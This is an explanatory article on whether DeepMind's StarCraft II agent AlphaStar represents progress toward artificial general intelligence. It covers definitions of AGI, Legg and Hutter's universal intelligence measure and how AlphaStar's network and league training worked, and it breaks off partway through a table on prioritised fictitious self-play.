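# Is mastering a video game a step toward artificial general intelligence? DeepMind's goal and the StarCraft II agents

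## What the question asks

AlphaStar is a computer program that plays StarCraft II, a strategy video game from the American company Blizzard. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company that Google owns, built it. According to DeepMind's announcement *AlphaStar* (October 2019), the program outranked 99.8% of active players on Battle.net, the game's official server. It cannot play any other game, and even within StarCraft II it uses a separate neural network (a program that learns by adjusting large numbers of internal values) for each of the three sides a player can choose. In *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind acknowledged that its successful game-playing programs, including AlphaStar, could not take up another game without training again from scratch.

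DeepMind's goal was broader than winning video games. When it first showed the program, in an earlier post also titled *AlphaStar* (January 2019), it called the advance “a step forward in our mission to create intelligent systems”. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what “a step” means and what it is supposed to lead to.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system able to do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 and later co-founded DeepMind. Definitions still differ. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several, including one that requires flexibility and reliability comparable to human intelligence and another that requires a machine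 to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. These definitions require different levels of ability, but they all require breadth, which AlphaStar lacks.

### How a program learns to play

In this field, an agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe about the smallest useful example in *StarCraft II*. They released the game as a research tool with some practice exercises. In one, the agent controls a single soldier who has to reach a marked spot on a small map.

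Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn more reward. In the soldier exercise, the agent earns one point each time the soldier reaches the spot. An untrained agent moves him more or less at random, and he occasionally gets there. The training procedure then adjusts the program to make the choices that led there more likely. After enough repetitions, the agent moves him straight to the spot, although nobody wrote a rule for doing so.

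Imitation learning trains an agent to predict and copy the recorded actions of human players. At a given moment in a recorded game, the agent guesses what the player did next and is corrected if the guess is wrong. If good players nearly always build an extra worker in the opening seconds, the agent learns to build one too, even if it has never won a game.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. The idea is old. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, credits Arthur Samuel with a program that learned checkers by playing against itself. A well-known fault of self-play is that each version can beat the one before it and the agent can still end up where it started. DeepMind illustrated this with rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock gives way to a version that favours paper,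 then to one that favours scissors, then to one that favours rock again.

### StarCraft II and why it is hard

In a standard game, two players face each other on a map. Each picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies, and starts with a small base and a few workers. To win, a player must gather resources, construct production buildings, amass an army and destroy all of the opponent's buildings (Vinyals and colleagues, 2017). Players see only the parts of the map where they have units, so they must send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. Both players act at the same time instead of taking turns. A game takes roughly ten minutes, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), the scientific paper on AlphaStar, but some games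 last up to an hour.

DeepMind's January post gave five reasons why StarCraft II is difficult for a machine. No single strategy is best, so a program that perfects one plan will lose to an opponent who prepares for it. Much of the information is hidden. Consequences arrive late, and a choice of building in the second minute may decide a battle in the fifteenth. The game runs in real time, so an agent that decides slowly misses its chance to act. Finally, by DeepMind's count, there are about 10<sup>26</sup> legal actions at each step.

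That last number is so large because one AlphaStar action combines several choices: what to do (out of several hundred types of action), which of the player's units should do it, where, and when the agent will next look at the game. The choice of units contributes most of the size, since sixty units can form 2<sup>60</sup> groups, or about 10<sup>18</sup>. Multiplying that by about 65,000 target points on a 256 by 256 grid and by a few hundred action types gives more than 10<sup>25</sup> combinations, even without timing. This is a rough reconstruction, not DeepMind's arithmetic, and nearly all of these combinations would be pointless in play.

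The count also depends on how the agent connects to the game. Two years earlier, Vinyals and colleagues had put it at about 10<sup>8</sup> for an interface in which the agent selects units by drawing a box on the screen and gives the order as a separate action. The two figures differ by eighteen orders of magnitude for the same game, so neither is a good measure of how much harder StarCraft II is than, say, Go. Both are large enough that blind trial and error has little chance of success. The 2017 experiments support this, since standard reinforcement learning agents reached the level of a novice on the small exercises and made no significant progress on the full game.

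### Narrow skill, and what carries over

Suppose a chess champion spends an evening with a board game she has never seen. A friend explains the rules, she loses the first game, and by the end of the evening she plays decently. Some of her chess skills carry over, such as looking a few moves ahead or giving up a piece for a better position. A chess program couldn't learn the game this way, because it has no way to take in the new rules and can evaluate only chess positions.

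The champion's evening shows transfer, which is the use of what was learned on one task to do better, or learn faster, on another. The program, by contrast, has benchmark mastery, which is high performance on a fixed test under the conditions for which it was trained. Generalisation is closely related to transfer and means good performance in situations that did not occur in training. It can be modest (a new chess position) or very demanding (a different game).

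A narrow system has mastered one task, or a small family of tasks, and cannot do others without new training. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, use the stock example of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers. They compare such programs to bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. Neither animal can learn to do the other's work, while a human who watches them can learn both. They also mention a recurring complaint that once researchers work out how to make a machine do something, people stop regarding it as intelligence. The complaint is partly fair, since chess did lose its standing as a sign of intelligence after Deep Blue. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that even those who complain agree that something important is missing, and they describe an emerging consensus that it is generality.

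It helps to separate skill from breadth, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) do in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They define performance as how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality as the range of tasks it does that well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as an example of “Virtuoso Narrow AI” on this scheme, where virtuoso means the 99th percentile of skilled adults. AlphaStar seems to belong in the same category. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and they propose five levels of generality instead. The change makes no difference for AlphaStar, but it would matter for an agent that plays fifty games and does nothing else, since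 neither “narrow” nor “general” fits it.

How a system acquires a skill also matters. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. He argues that a system with unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still hardly generalise. By that standard, the chess champion showed intelligence by learning in a single evening.

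The word “general” can describe a trained agent or the method that produced it. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained separately on each, so nothing it learned about chess helped it at Go. Similarly, when Vinyals and colleagues called their approach to StarCraft II general-purpose, they meant the learning methods rather than the trained agent. They considered those methods “in principle applicable to other complex domains”.

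### Four senses of “a step”

A game result can be a step toward AGI in the sense that it measures progress. On this reading, AlphaStar's rank matters for what it indicates about AI as a whole. Games have advantages as measures. Vinyals and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a game has a clear measure of success and that strong human players are available for comparison. They also noted that somebody other than the researchers designed the game to be difficult, so the researchers have not shaped the challenge to suit their own algorithms.

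But a score can rise for reasons unrelated to general ability. Togelius gives an example from a car-racing competition for AI programs. In the first years, the leading entries used neural networks, trained by a process modelled on evolution, to keep the car on the track. Later, most of the best entries used simple hand-written rules to do this, and used learning only to memorise the track's shape. Togelius thought the improvement in driving was very little evidence of progress in intelligence. His remedy was to test programs on games that their designers had never seen. Burnell and colleagues call for a similar approach on a larger scale, using private tasks in varied formats, with human results collected under the same conditions. The relevant evidence is therefore whether systems that do better at the game also do better at tasks nobody prepared them for.

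The result can instead be a source of methods. The score then hardly matters, and the question is whether the techniques researchers developed are useful elsewhere. DeepMind suggested weather prediction, climate modelling and language understanding in its January post, and the scientific paper added personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics. Such expectations are easy to state, and better evidence would be a technique that has a measurable benefit outside games and a record of where it came from. The origin matters because game research also borrows from other fields. By DeepMind's own description, AlphaStar used techniques from language modelling, and if one of them later succeeds in language, that doesn't show that the StarCraft work was useful. Researchers might also have found the same method about as soon without the game.

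A stronger claim is that the trained agent carries skill from the game to its next task, as the champion did. Researchers can test this directly by giving the trained agent a new task and comparing it with an agent that starts from nothing. In 2021, DeepMind reported such a comparison for agents trained on a very large number of small games. With 30 minutes of further training, they adapted to a new and complex task that agents starting from scratch could not learn at all. Such results have to be judged partly by how different the new task is from the old one. An agent that copes with an unfamiliar StarCraft II map has generalised to some extent, but one that learned a different strategy game faster because of its StarCraft II training would be much closer to the champion.

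Finally, games may be a training ground for broader agents. The hope is that training on a wide enough variety of games and worlds produces abilities that no single game would have taught, even if mastery of any one game does not carry over. The evidence would be that performance on games kept out of training improves as the range of training games grows. That would still leave open whether the improvement extends beyond games, and whether games teach an agent anything it could not learn more easily from other material, such as text.

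A result can be a step in some of these senses and not in others, in almost any combination. The racing competition produced better scores without better algorithms. A program that loses every match might still contain an idea that others go on to use. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but its skill at chess did not transfer beyond chess. This makes it easy to answer an objection to a game result in one sense by defending the result in another. In its two posts of 2019, DeepMind used several senses at once, presenting games as a way to test AI systems, AlphaStar's techniques as potentially useful for other problems, and StarCraft as a training ground for its approaches to learning. The company did not claim in either post that AlphaStar itself could do anything outside StarCraft II.

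## How DeepMind's goal gives games a role

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and a teenage games programmer, started DeepMind in 2010. In a profile in the Indian newspaper Mint, he describes his plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." This leaves open what solving intelligence would involve, but his co-founder Legg had already proposed a definition of intelligence with the researcher Marcus Hutter. That definition partly explains why DeepMind spent so long on games, though it also implies that mastering any single game is worth very little.

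### Legg and Hutter's definition

Legg and Hutter define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): “Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.” They had first surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

An environment, in this sense, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins both coins if she is right. The player is the agent, the coin-tossing is the environment and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and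 change her guess. It seemed to Legg and Hutter that any game, puzzle or test could take this form.

To get a number out of the definition, they add up the agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The symbols mean the following:

- π (pi) is the agent, which is formally a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far.
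- μ (mu) is a single environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sign Σ means that the terms for all of them are added together.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A long random string has high complexity, because there is usually no shorter way to produce it than to spell it out.
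- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment, and each additional bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

They needed weights because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call that the intelligent answer. The weights ensure that an agent that bets on simple patterns does well on average.

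Suppose only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist plays the most complex one perfectly but gets no reward in the others, while a generalist gets half the possible reward in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.5 |
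| **Weighted total** | | | **about 0.001** | **about 0.14** |

The generalist is mediocre at everything but scores more than 140 times as high. Mastering C would raise its total by about 0.0005, or less than half a percent.

Legg and Hutter judge Deep Blue, the chess computer, the same way. Their measure gives little weight to complex environments such as chess, and Deep Blue can do nothing but play chess, so its universal intelligence is very low. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, repeats the best one nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random.

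AlphaStar would fare no better, because StarCraft II takes far more code to describe than chess. Even if the whole game fit in one kilobyte, its weight would be 2<sup>−8192</sup>, or about 10<sup>−2466</sup>. On this definition, reaching Grandmaster level adds one term to the sum, which is too small to make a practical difference.

That is the score of the trained program. One could instead treat the whole training procedure as the agent and let it learn in each environment. This would be more generous to AlphaStar, since the same procedure could presumably learn other games. But an agent's V is lower if it misses reward while learning, so the measure favours agents that learn quickly. In the version of AlphaStar that DeepMind presented in January 2019, each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. The procedure also started from recorded human games, which most environments in E would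 not supply.

### Problems with the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent because K is not computable. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, so researchers can only approximate K. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and suggested estimating Υ by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by the length of the program. They also argued that a definition doesn't also have to be a practical test. That seems fair, but it means that neither DeepMind nor anyone else has ever measured progress with this formula, though it is useful for thinking about what should count as progress.

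A more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the computer that runs the programs. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language, since a task that takes one line in one language may take fifty in another. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but because K is in an exponent, even a few bits can make a large difference.

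In the toy example, suppose a new machine immediately starts environment C when given any program that begins with 1. For a program that begins with 0, it runs the rest of the code as the old machine would. C now has a complexity of 1 bit, and A and B go up to 3 and 6 bits. The specialist's score rises from 0.001 to 0.5 and the generalist gets only 0.32, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

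In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could alter agents' relative scores, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter's much more pessimistic *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) concluded that this kind of intelligence is “entirely subjective”. Nobody has found an agreed way to say which machines are natural, although the one in the toy example is obviously contrived and a natural-looking one would not come with StarCraft II built in.

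*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also criticizes the weights, pointing out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the rest. In the toy example, an agent that masters A and fails at everything else scores 0.25, well above the generalist. So the formula rewards breadth only to the extent that it includes success in simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

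These objections weaken the formula more than the sentence it came from. Even without Occam's razor, a single game would count for little, because any weighting spread over a great many environments gives each one only a little weight. Giving StarCraft II more would require some reason to think it is special.

The definition also gives games an obvious use. Testing an agent in a wide range of environments requires a large supply of them, each with observations, actions and a reward. Video games are a ready-made supply, and the score serves as the reward. What the definition calls for, though, is one agent that copes with many games, preferably including simple ones. On that view, a single agent that played dozens of old arcade games tolerably would be a bigger advance than a StarCraft II champion. (The formula says only how to score such an agent. DeepMind researchers later made the separate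 claim that pursuing reward is enough to produce general ability.)

### What DeepMind said it wanted from games

DeepMind began with arcade games for Atari consoles. According to Mint, its first program played Pong for months without winning a point, then became very hard to beat. At Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the program was weak after 100 games, as good as any human after 300 and superhuman after 500. DeepMind published this work between 2013 and 2015. Hassabis reportedly toasted the results at a company meeting and said the technology would one day win a Nobel Prize. He shared one in 2024 for the protein-structure program AlphaFold. People tend to remember predictions that came true, so the story is weak evidence of what DeepMind expected at the time. But it fits the order of Hassabis's two steps, in which games help build intelligence and science is the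 purpose.

*DeepMind Lab* (2016) explicitly links games to the definition. The paper introduced a platform for training agents in three-dimensional worlds, which DeepMind built on the engine of the shooting game Quake III Arena. The paper cites Legg and Hutter on what general intelligence measures, and it describes the platform as being for AGI research into skills such as navigation, planning and vision.

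StarCraft II entered the programme in November 2016, when Vinyals announced the project at Blizzard's fan convention in California. *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, 2016) describes DeepMind's mission as building programs that could learn to solve any complex problem “without needing to be told how”. StarCraft appealed to Vinyals as a bridge to the messy real world because an agent would have to remember what its scouts had seen, plan far ahead and change its plans when new information came in. He thought these skills “could ultimately transfer to real-world tasks”.

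So in 2016, DeepMind's hope was at least partly about what an agent would learn. In the same announcement, Vinyals also praised games as a quick way to develop and test more flexible algorithms.

Nine months later, DeepMind released its StarCraft II research tools. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, wrote that DeepMind tests its agents “in a wide range of environments”, Legg and Hutter's phrase. They now presented games mainly as benchmarks and did not repeat the idea that skills learned in StarCraft might transfer to the real world.

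By January 2019, AlphaStar had beaten two professional players. DeepMind called StarCraft “just a game, albeit a complex one” but suggested that AlphaStar's techniques could help with other problems. It thought the neural network's design might suit tasks with long sequences, such as translation, and it expected the training method to be useful in research on safe and robust AI. Professionals had often beaten earlier StarCraft programs by provoking their mistakes in inventive ways, and AlphaStar's training was supposed to remove such weaknesses before an opponent could find them. DeepMind mentioned energy as a field where such robustness might matter.

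In October 2019, after the program had reached Grandmaster level, DeepMind described the results as “strong evidence that general-purpose learning techniques can scale AI systems” to complex environments with several actors. By then, DeepMind expected its way of training agents to apply to many other domains, and it hoped the methods would advance its own research on real-world problems.

DeepMind's emphasis shifted from transfer to methods, although algorithms were part of its case from the start. The shift affects what AlphaStar can show. DeepMind could have tested its 2016 hope for transfer by giving the trained agent a different task. The later hope, that the methods would be useful elsewhere, could still be met even if the agent was useless outside StarCraft II, as AlphaStar was. In its 2019 announcements, DeepMind neither withdrew the earlier idea nor reported testing it.

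Neither announcement contains the term AGI. In January, DeepMind wrote of “intelligent systems” that would help to solve scientific problems, and in October it wrote of “robust and flexible agents”. Anyone who quotes DeepMind as calling AlphaStar a step toward AGI is therefore drawing an inference from the announcements and the company's wider aims. The inference is reasonable, because *DeepMind Lab* had used the term for game research three years earlier.

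These were also company announcements, and a company gains from making its results look important. DeepMind's game projects involved public events, including a launch at a fan convention and an exhibition match against a professional. By Hassabis's count, AlphaGo had an audience of more than 200 million. Both of the 2019 posts thank the communications and events teams. This is a reason to be cautious about phrases such as "a step forward", though it doesn't show that DeepMind chose its games for publicity.

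A defender could reply that the claims to judge are those in the scientific papers, because reviewers check them. This has some merit, since the researchers claimed wider use for their methods only “in principle” in the AlphaStar paper, while the company said in its announcement that it expected them to apply more widely. But the difference is small, because the researchers also listed practical uses.

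### What Hassabis says now

DeepMind's founder wrote *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) in March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol. In it, he uses the term AGI freely and describes AlphaGo as the start of a path toward AGI. He calls the scientific models DeepMind has built since then impressive but “highly specialized”, and says fundamental breakthroughs will need general systems that can find connections between subjects.

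He expects that AGI will need to combine three things. The first is the kind of world model that DeepMind is trying to build with Gemini, its general-purpose model trained on text, images, audio, video and code. The second is the search and planning that AlphaGo used to look for good moves. He sees the same approach in AlphaProof, a later program that proves mathematical statements. The third is the ability to call on specialised tools, so that a general system could, for example, get a protein's structure from AlphaFold.

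Hassabis mentions neither AlphaStar nor StarCraft. The omission doesn't mean much, since he was marking an anniversary of AlphaGo and didn't have to list everything. But he does mention half a dozen other projects, and the ingredients he lists don't include AlphaStar's most distinctive idea, a league of training partners trained to expose the main agent's weaknesses. His plan does allow for narrow systems as tools that a general system can use. AlphaFold fits that role well, but AlphaStar doesn't, because hardly anyone needs a tool that wins StarCraft II games.

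Hassabis also sets a standard for creativity that no result in playing a game could meet. AlphaGo's most famous move, which commentators at first took for a mistake, was a new idea within Go, but he thinks true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go.

Later in 2026, he told Mint that by AGI he means a system that matches all of the brain's cognitive abilities, and that he expects it within two to three years. Earlier that year he had estimated three to five. He no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day, and is now its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

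### Where game systems stand on DeepMind's scales

DeepMind researchers have since proposed more practical ways to judge progress than Υ. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, turn their distinction between performance and generality into a grid, with rows for performance levels 0 to 5 and columns for narrow and general systems. They put Deep Blue and AlphaGo at level 4 (the 99th percentile) in the narrow column. AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish are at level 5, which is for systems that outperform every human. AlphaStar isn't in the grid, but its rank above 99.8% of active players would suggest level 4, since a few humans were still ahead of it.

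In September 2023, the same researchers placed ChatGPT and similar systems at level 1 of the general column because, on most tasks, they were at best somewhat better than an unskilled human. In the grid, a superhuman Go player therefore counts as narrow AI, while a rather unreliable chatbot counts as "Emerging AGI". A narrow system can rise from level 1 to level 5 without getting closer to the general column, which requires handling a wide range of tasks, including learning new ones.

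The researchers also set out principles for choosing those tasks. One is to choose tasks that people value in real life, even if this means giving up traditional measures that are easy to automate or quantify. This is awkward for games, because a win rate is just such a measure. The researchers count social and artistic value too, so the principle doesn't exclude games outright, but it would be hard to justify giving a game much weight merely because its results are easy to measure.

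DeepMind's latest proposal dates from March 2026. Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and report a profile showing what percentage of those people it outperforms in each faculty. They argue that a serious weakness in even one faculty probably means the system can't do some things that most people can.

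An assessor would learn little about any of this from a StarCraft II rank. The framework calls for tasks that isolate one faculty, while StarCraft II draws on perception, memory, planning and several others at once, so a high rank doesn't show which of them is strong. The framework also calls for tasks the system has not seen before, and AlphaStar had trained only on StarCraft II. The game also rewards quick reactions, while Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately. They admit that good tests are still missing for several faculties, including learning and attention. When DeepMind announced the framework, it launched a public competition to create such tests.

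Legg contributed to all three schemes. The 2007 measure gives humans no special place, and Legg and Hutter even wondered whether people would score very highly on it, because so much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses. The two later schemes compare systems with people. StarCraft II counts for little under all three. The 2007 measure gives it a tiny weight because it is complicated, while the later schemes give it little credit because it is a single task that the system has practised. Their agreement makes the low value of a single game more convincing than the 2007 formula alone would.

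### What could have counted against the goal

Unlike a definition, DeepMind's claims about games could have been proven wrong, at least in principle, though some were riskier than others.

The broad claim that work on games leads toward general intelligence was at almost no risk of being refuted. After standard agents failed at the full game of StarCraft II in 2017, Vinyals and colleagues concluded that further breakthroughs were necessary, and they recommended the game to other researchers partly because it was so hard. When AlphaStar won two years later, DeepMind counted that as progress toward its mission. If a defeat shows that the game is usefully difficult and a victory shows that the research is working, no result can count against the programme. Many long research programmes are like this, and it doesn't make them worthless, but success can't strengthen the claim much if failure would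 not have weakened it.

AlphaStar's success was informative because DeepMind's claim about general-purpose learning techniques could easily have failed. According to the January 2019 announcement, the best earlier StarCraft programs had relied on hand-designed parts, restricted rules, simplified maps or superhuman abilities such as extreme speed. Learning might have stalled, with hand-built programs still ahead. In October, DeepMind reported that one standard technique, training agents against a mixture of all their past versions, never made them strong enough, which is why it developed the league.

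DeepMind also wrote in October that its agents would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge, which they got by imitating human players. The evidence therefore shows only that general-purpose techniques can master a game as complex as StarCraft II when they can start from a large collection of expert play. That falls well short of the 2016 ambition of programs that need nobody to tell them how to solve a problem, and many real-world problems have no such collection.

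Vinyals's 2016 suggestion was much easier to test than the forecasts about weather, climate and language, for which DeepMind gave no date and no measure for judging them wrong. Comparing AlphaStar with an untrained agent on some new task would have been enough to test the suggestion, and AlphaStar could have failed.

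## How AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft II

DeepMind credited general-purpose learning techniques with AlphaStar's success. Whether that is fair depends on how the program worked and how much of it DeepMind designed specifically for StarCraft II. The version DeepMind announced in January 2019 differed in many ways from the one that later reached Grandmaster level, though people often confuse the two because they share a name. Except where it mentions January, this section describes the later version, which Vinyals and colleagues presented in their scientific paper.

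### What goes in and what comes out

Instead of an image of the screen, the game sends AlphaStar a list of the units it can currently observe, with their properties, along with an overview map and figures such as its stock of minerals. For enemy units outside the camera's view, the list gives only the owner, type and position. It also includes some information that a human player would have to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit.

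Suppose eight of AlphaStar's soldiers are guarding a base when an enemy tank comes into view. Several parts of the network deal with this:

- A transformer relates every unit on the list to every other. Language models use the same component to relate the words in a sentence. Here, it can register that three of the soldiers are within the tank's range.
- A separate part processes the overview map. Scatter connections, which were new in AlphaStar, put information about each unit at the matching place on the map, so the network can combine what a unit is with where it is.
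- An LSTM (long short-term memory) carries information from one step to the next. If a scout saw a tank factory four minutes ago, this is how the network can still take it into account. According to notes by Yekun (2019) on the published details of the architecture, it has three layers of 384 units each.
- The output stage puts together an order, such as telling five of the soldiers to attack the tank.

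The output stage is how AlphaStar copes with 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions. It starts with the type of action, then decides how long to wait before looking at the game again, whether to queue the order behind earlier ones, which units should carry it out and what the target is. Each choice depends on the earlier ones:

P(action) = P(type) × P(delay | type) × P(queue | type, delay) × P(units | type, delay, queue) × P(target | all of these)

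The vertical bar means "given". With sixty units, the network needs to score a few hundred action types, fewer than 2,000 options as it picks units one by one, and about 65,000 points on the map. By a rough count, that makes fewer than 70,000 scores instead of 10<sup>26</sup>. The network picks units with a pointer network, which selects items from its own input list, so the number of options can grow with the army.

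Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts by adding them one at a time to a simpler network, which they trained only to imitate people. They measured how often each version beat "elite", one of the opponents built into the game. The simple network never won. Adding action delays raised the win rate to 7%, then the pointer network raised it to 36%, the transformer to 71% and the scatter connections to 87%. The design of the network clearly mattered a great deal, though each part's gain might have been different if the parts had been added in another order.

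Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaStar doesn't look ahead by trying out possible moves. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that its LSTM-based network had to learn some form of planning by itself. Searching ahead is difficult in StarCraft II because a program needs a model to predict what will happen next, and much of the information it would need is hidden.

### Imitating human players

Training began with 971,000 recorded games from a public collection, all by players in the top 22%. The network learned to predict each player's next action from the same kind of observations it would later get when it played.

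People play StarCraft II in different ways, and DeepMind wanted the network to keep that variety. DeepMind therefore extracted a summary, called z, from each recording. The summary lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input, so it could learn how someone plays when following that plan. DeepMind set z to zero 10% of the time so that the network would also learn to play without a plan.

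DeepMind then trained the network further on only 16,000 games, all won by players rated above 6,200. In games between two Protoss players, this raised the win rate against the elite opponent from 87% to 96%.

Before any reinforcement learning, these imitation agents had an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, better than 84% of players. This is impressive for a program trained only to predict other people's actions. But the agents were probably weaker than the typical player they had copied, because everyone in the main collection was rated above 3,500.

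### Learning from wins and losses

In the next stage, agents played full games against each other and received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each game involves thousands of actions, and it is hard to tell from the result alone which of them mattered. Each agent therefore also has a value function, which predicts the final result from the current situation. If the prediction rises from −0.2 to 0.3 after an attack, training can make that attack more likely without waiting for the end of the game.

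During training, the value function also receives the opponent's observations. This makes its predictions less noisy, since it can take account of an army that the agent can't see. The agent needs the value function only to learn, so this gives it no unfair advantage in the matches themselves. In a test against fixed opponents, agents won 82% of games when the value function had this information and 22% when it didn't.

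Another difficulty was that agents learned from games that slightly older versions of themselves had played. The usual correction multiplies the update for an action by

ρ = min(1, π<sub>new</sub>(a) / π<sub>old</sub>(a))

where π<sub>new</sub>(a) and π<sub>old</sub>(a) are the probabilities that the new and old versions give to action a. If the old version chose it 20% of the time and the new one would choose it 10% of the time, the update counts half. Over a long game with so many possible actions, the two versions soon disagree, and the correction cuts off most of what the agent could have learned. DeepMind therefore applied it to the choice of actions but not to the value function, accepting some bias there.

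It also added a method called the upgoing policy update, or UPGO. Suppose an agent opens well, then loses its army through a blunder and loses the game. An ordinary update could make the agent less likely to repeat the good opening. UPGO uses what happened in the game only as long as the agent's later actions were at least as good as expected. At the blunder, it uses the value function's prediction instead of the actual result, so the opening is still reinforced. Against fixed opponents, the basic algorithm won 49% of games. A better way of training the value function raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%.

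The agents also had to keep trying different strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly and lose more often, so trial and error will lead it to abandon them before it learns to use them well. Human players have already worked out how to use air units, and DeepMind used their games to keep the agents trying such strategies.

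One way it did this was to penalise an agent for moving away from the imitation agent's choices. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(p, q) = Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Here, p(a) and q(a) are the two probabilities for action a. The sum is zero if they agree on every action and grows as they differ more. An agent can still depart from human play, but only if doing so wins enough extra games to make up for the penalty.

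The other way was to pick a z from a human game and reward the agent for following it. For the opening, the reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's sequence and the human's, which is the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. If the human built a worker, a pylon and a gateway, and the agent left out the pylon, the distance was 1. For the rest of z, the agent lost reward for each item that differed. DeepMind gave the main agents each type of reward only 25% of the time. On Battle.net, it gave them no z, so they chose their own strategies.

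### Why the agents trained in a league

Plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as in DeepMind's rock-paper-scissors example, because each new version only has to beat the latest one. A common remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its past versions equally. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version played rock and the second played paper, the next faces each of them half the time. Paper then wins half the games and draws the rest, while scissors wins half and loses half, so the agent keeps playing paper. Scissors becomes the better choice only after more versions that play paper have joined the history. Over time, the history approaches an equal mix of all three, which no strategy can beat on average.

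Cycles like this also turned up among the StarCraft II agents. Vinyals and colleagues counted around three million cases in their training population in which one player beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first, each at least 70% of the time.

With hundreds of past versions, fictitious self-play wastes many games on opponents that the agent always beats. DeepMind's version, prioritised fictitious self-play, gives harder opponents more games. The chance that agent A will face opponent B is

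P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ<sub>C</sub> f(P[A beats C])

where the sum covers every candidate opponent C, and f turns A's chance of winning into a weight. The standard choice is f<sub>hard</sub>(x) = (1 − x)<sup>p</sup>, where a higher p puts more emphasis on the hardest opponents. The alternative f<sub>var</sub>(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents at about the agent's own level, so that a weak agent doesn't spend all its time losing. For three opponents and p = 2, the formula works out like this:

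| A's win rate against the opponent | Share of games with equal weights | Share with f<sub>hard</sub> | Share with f<sub>var</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
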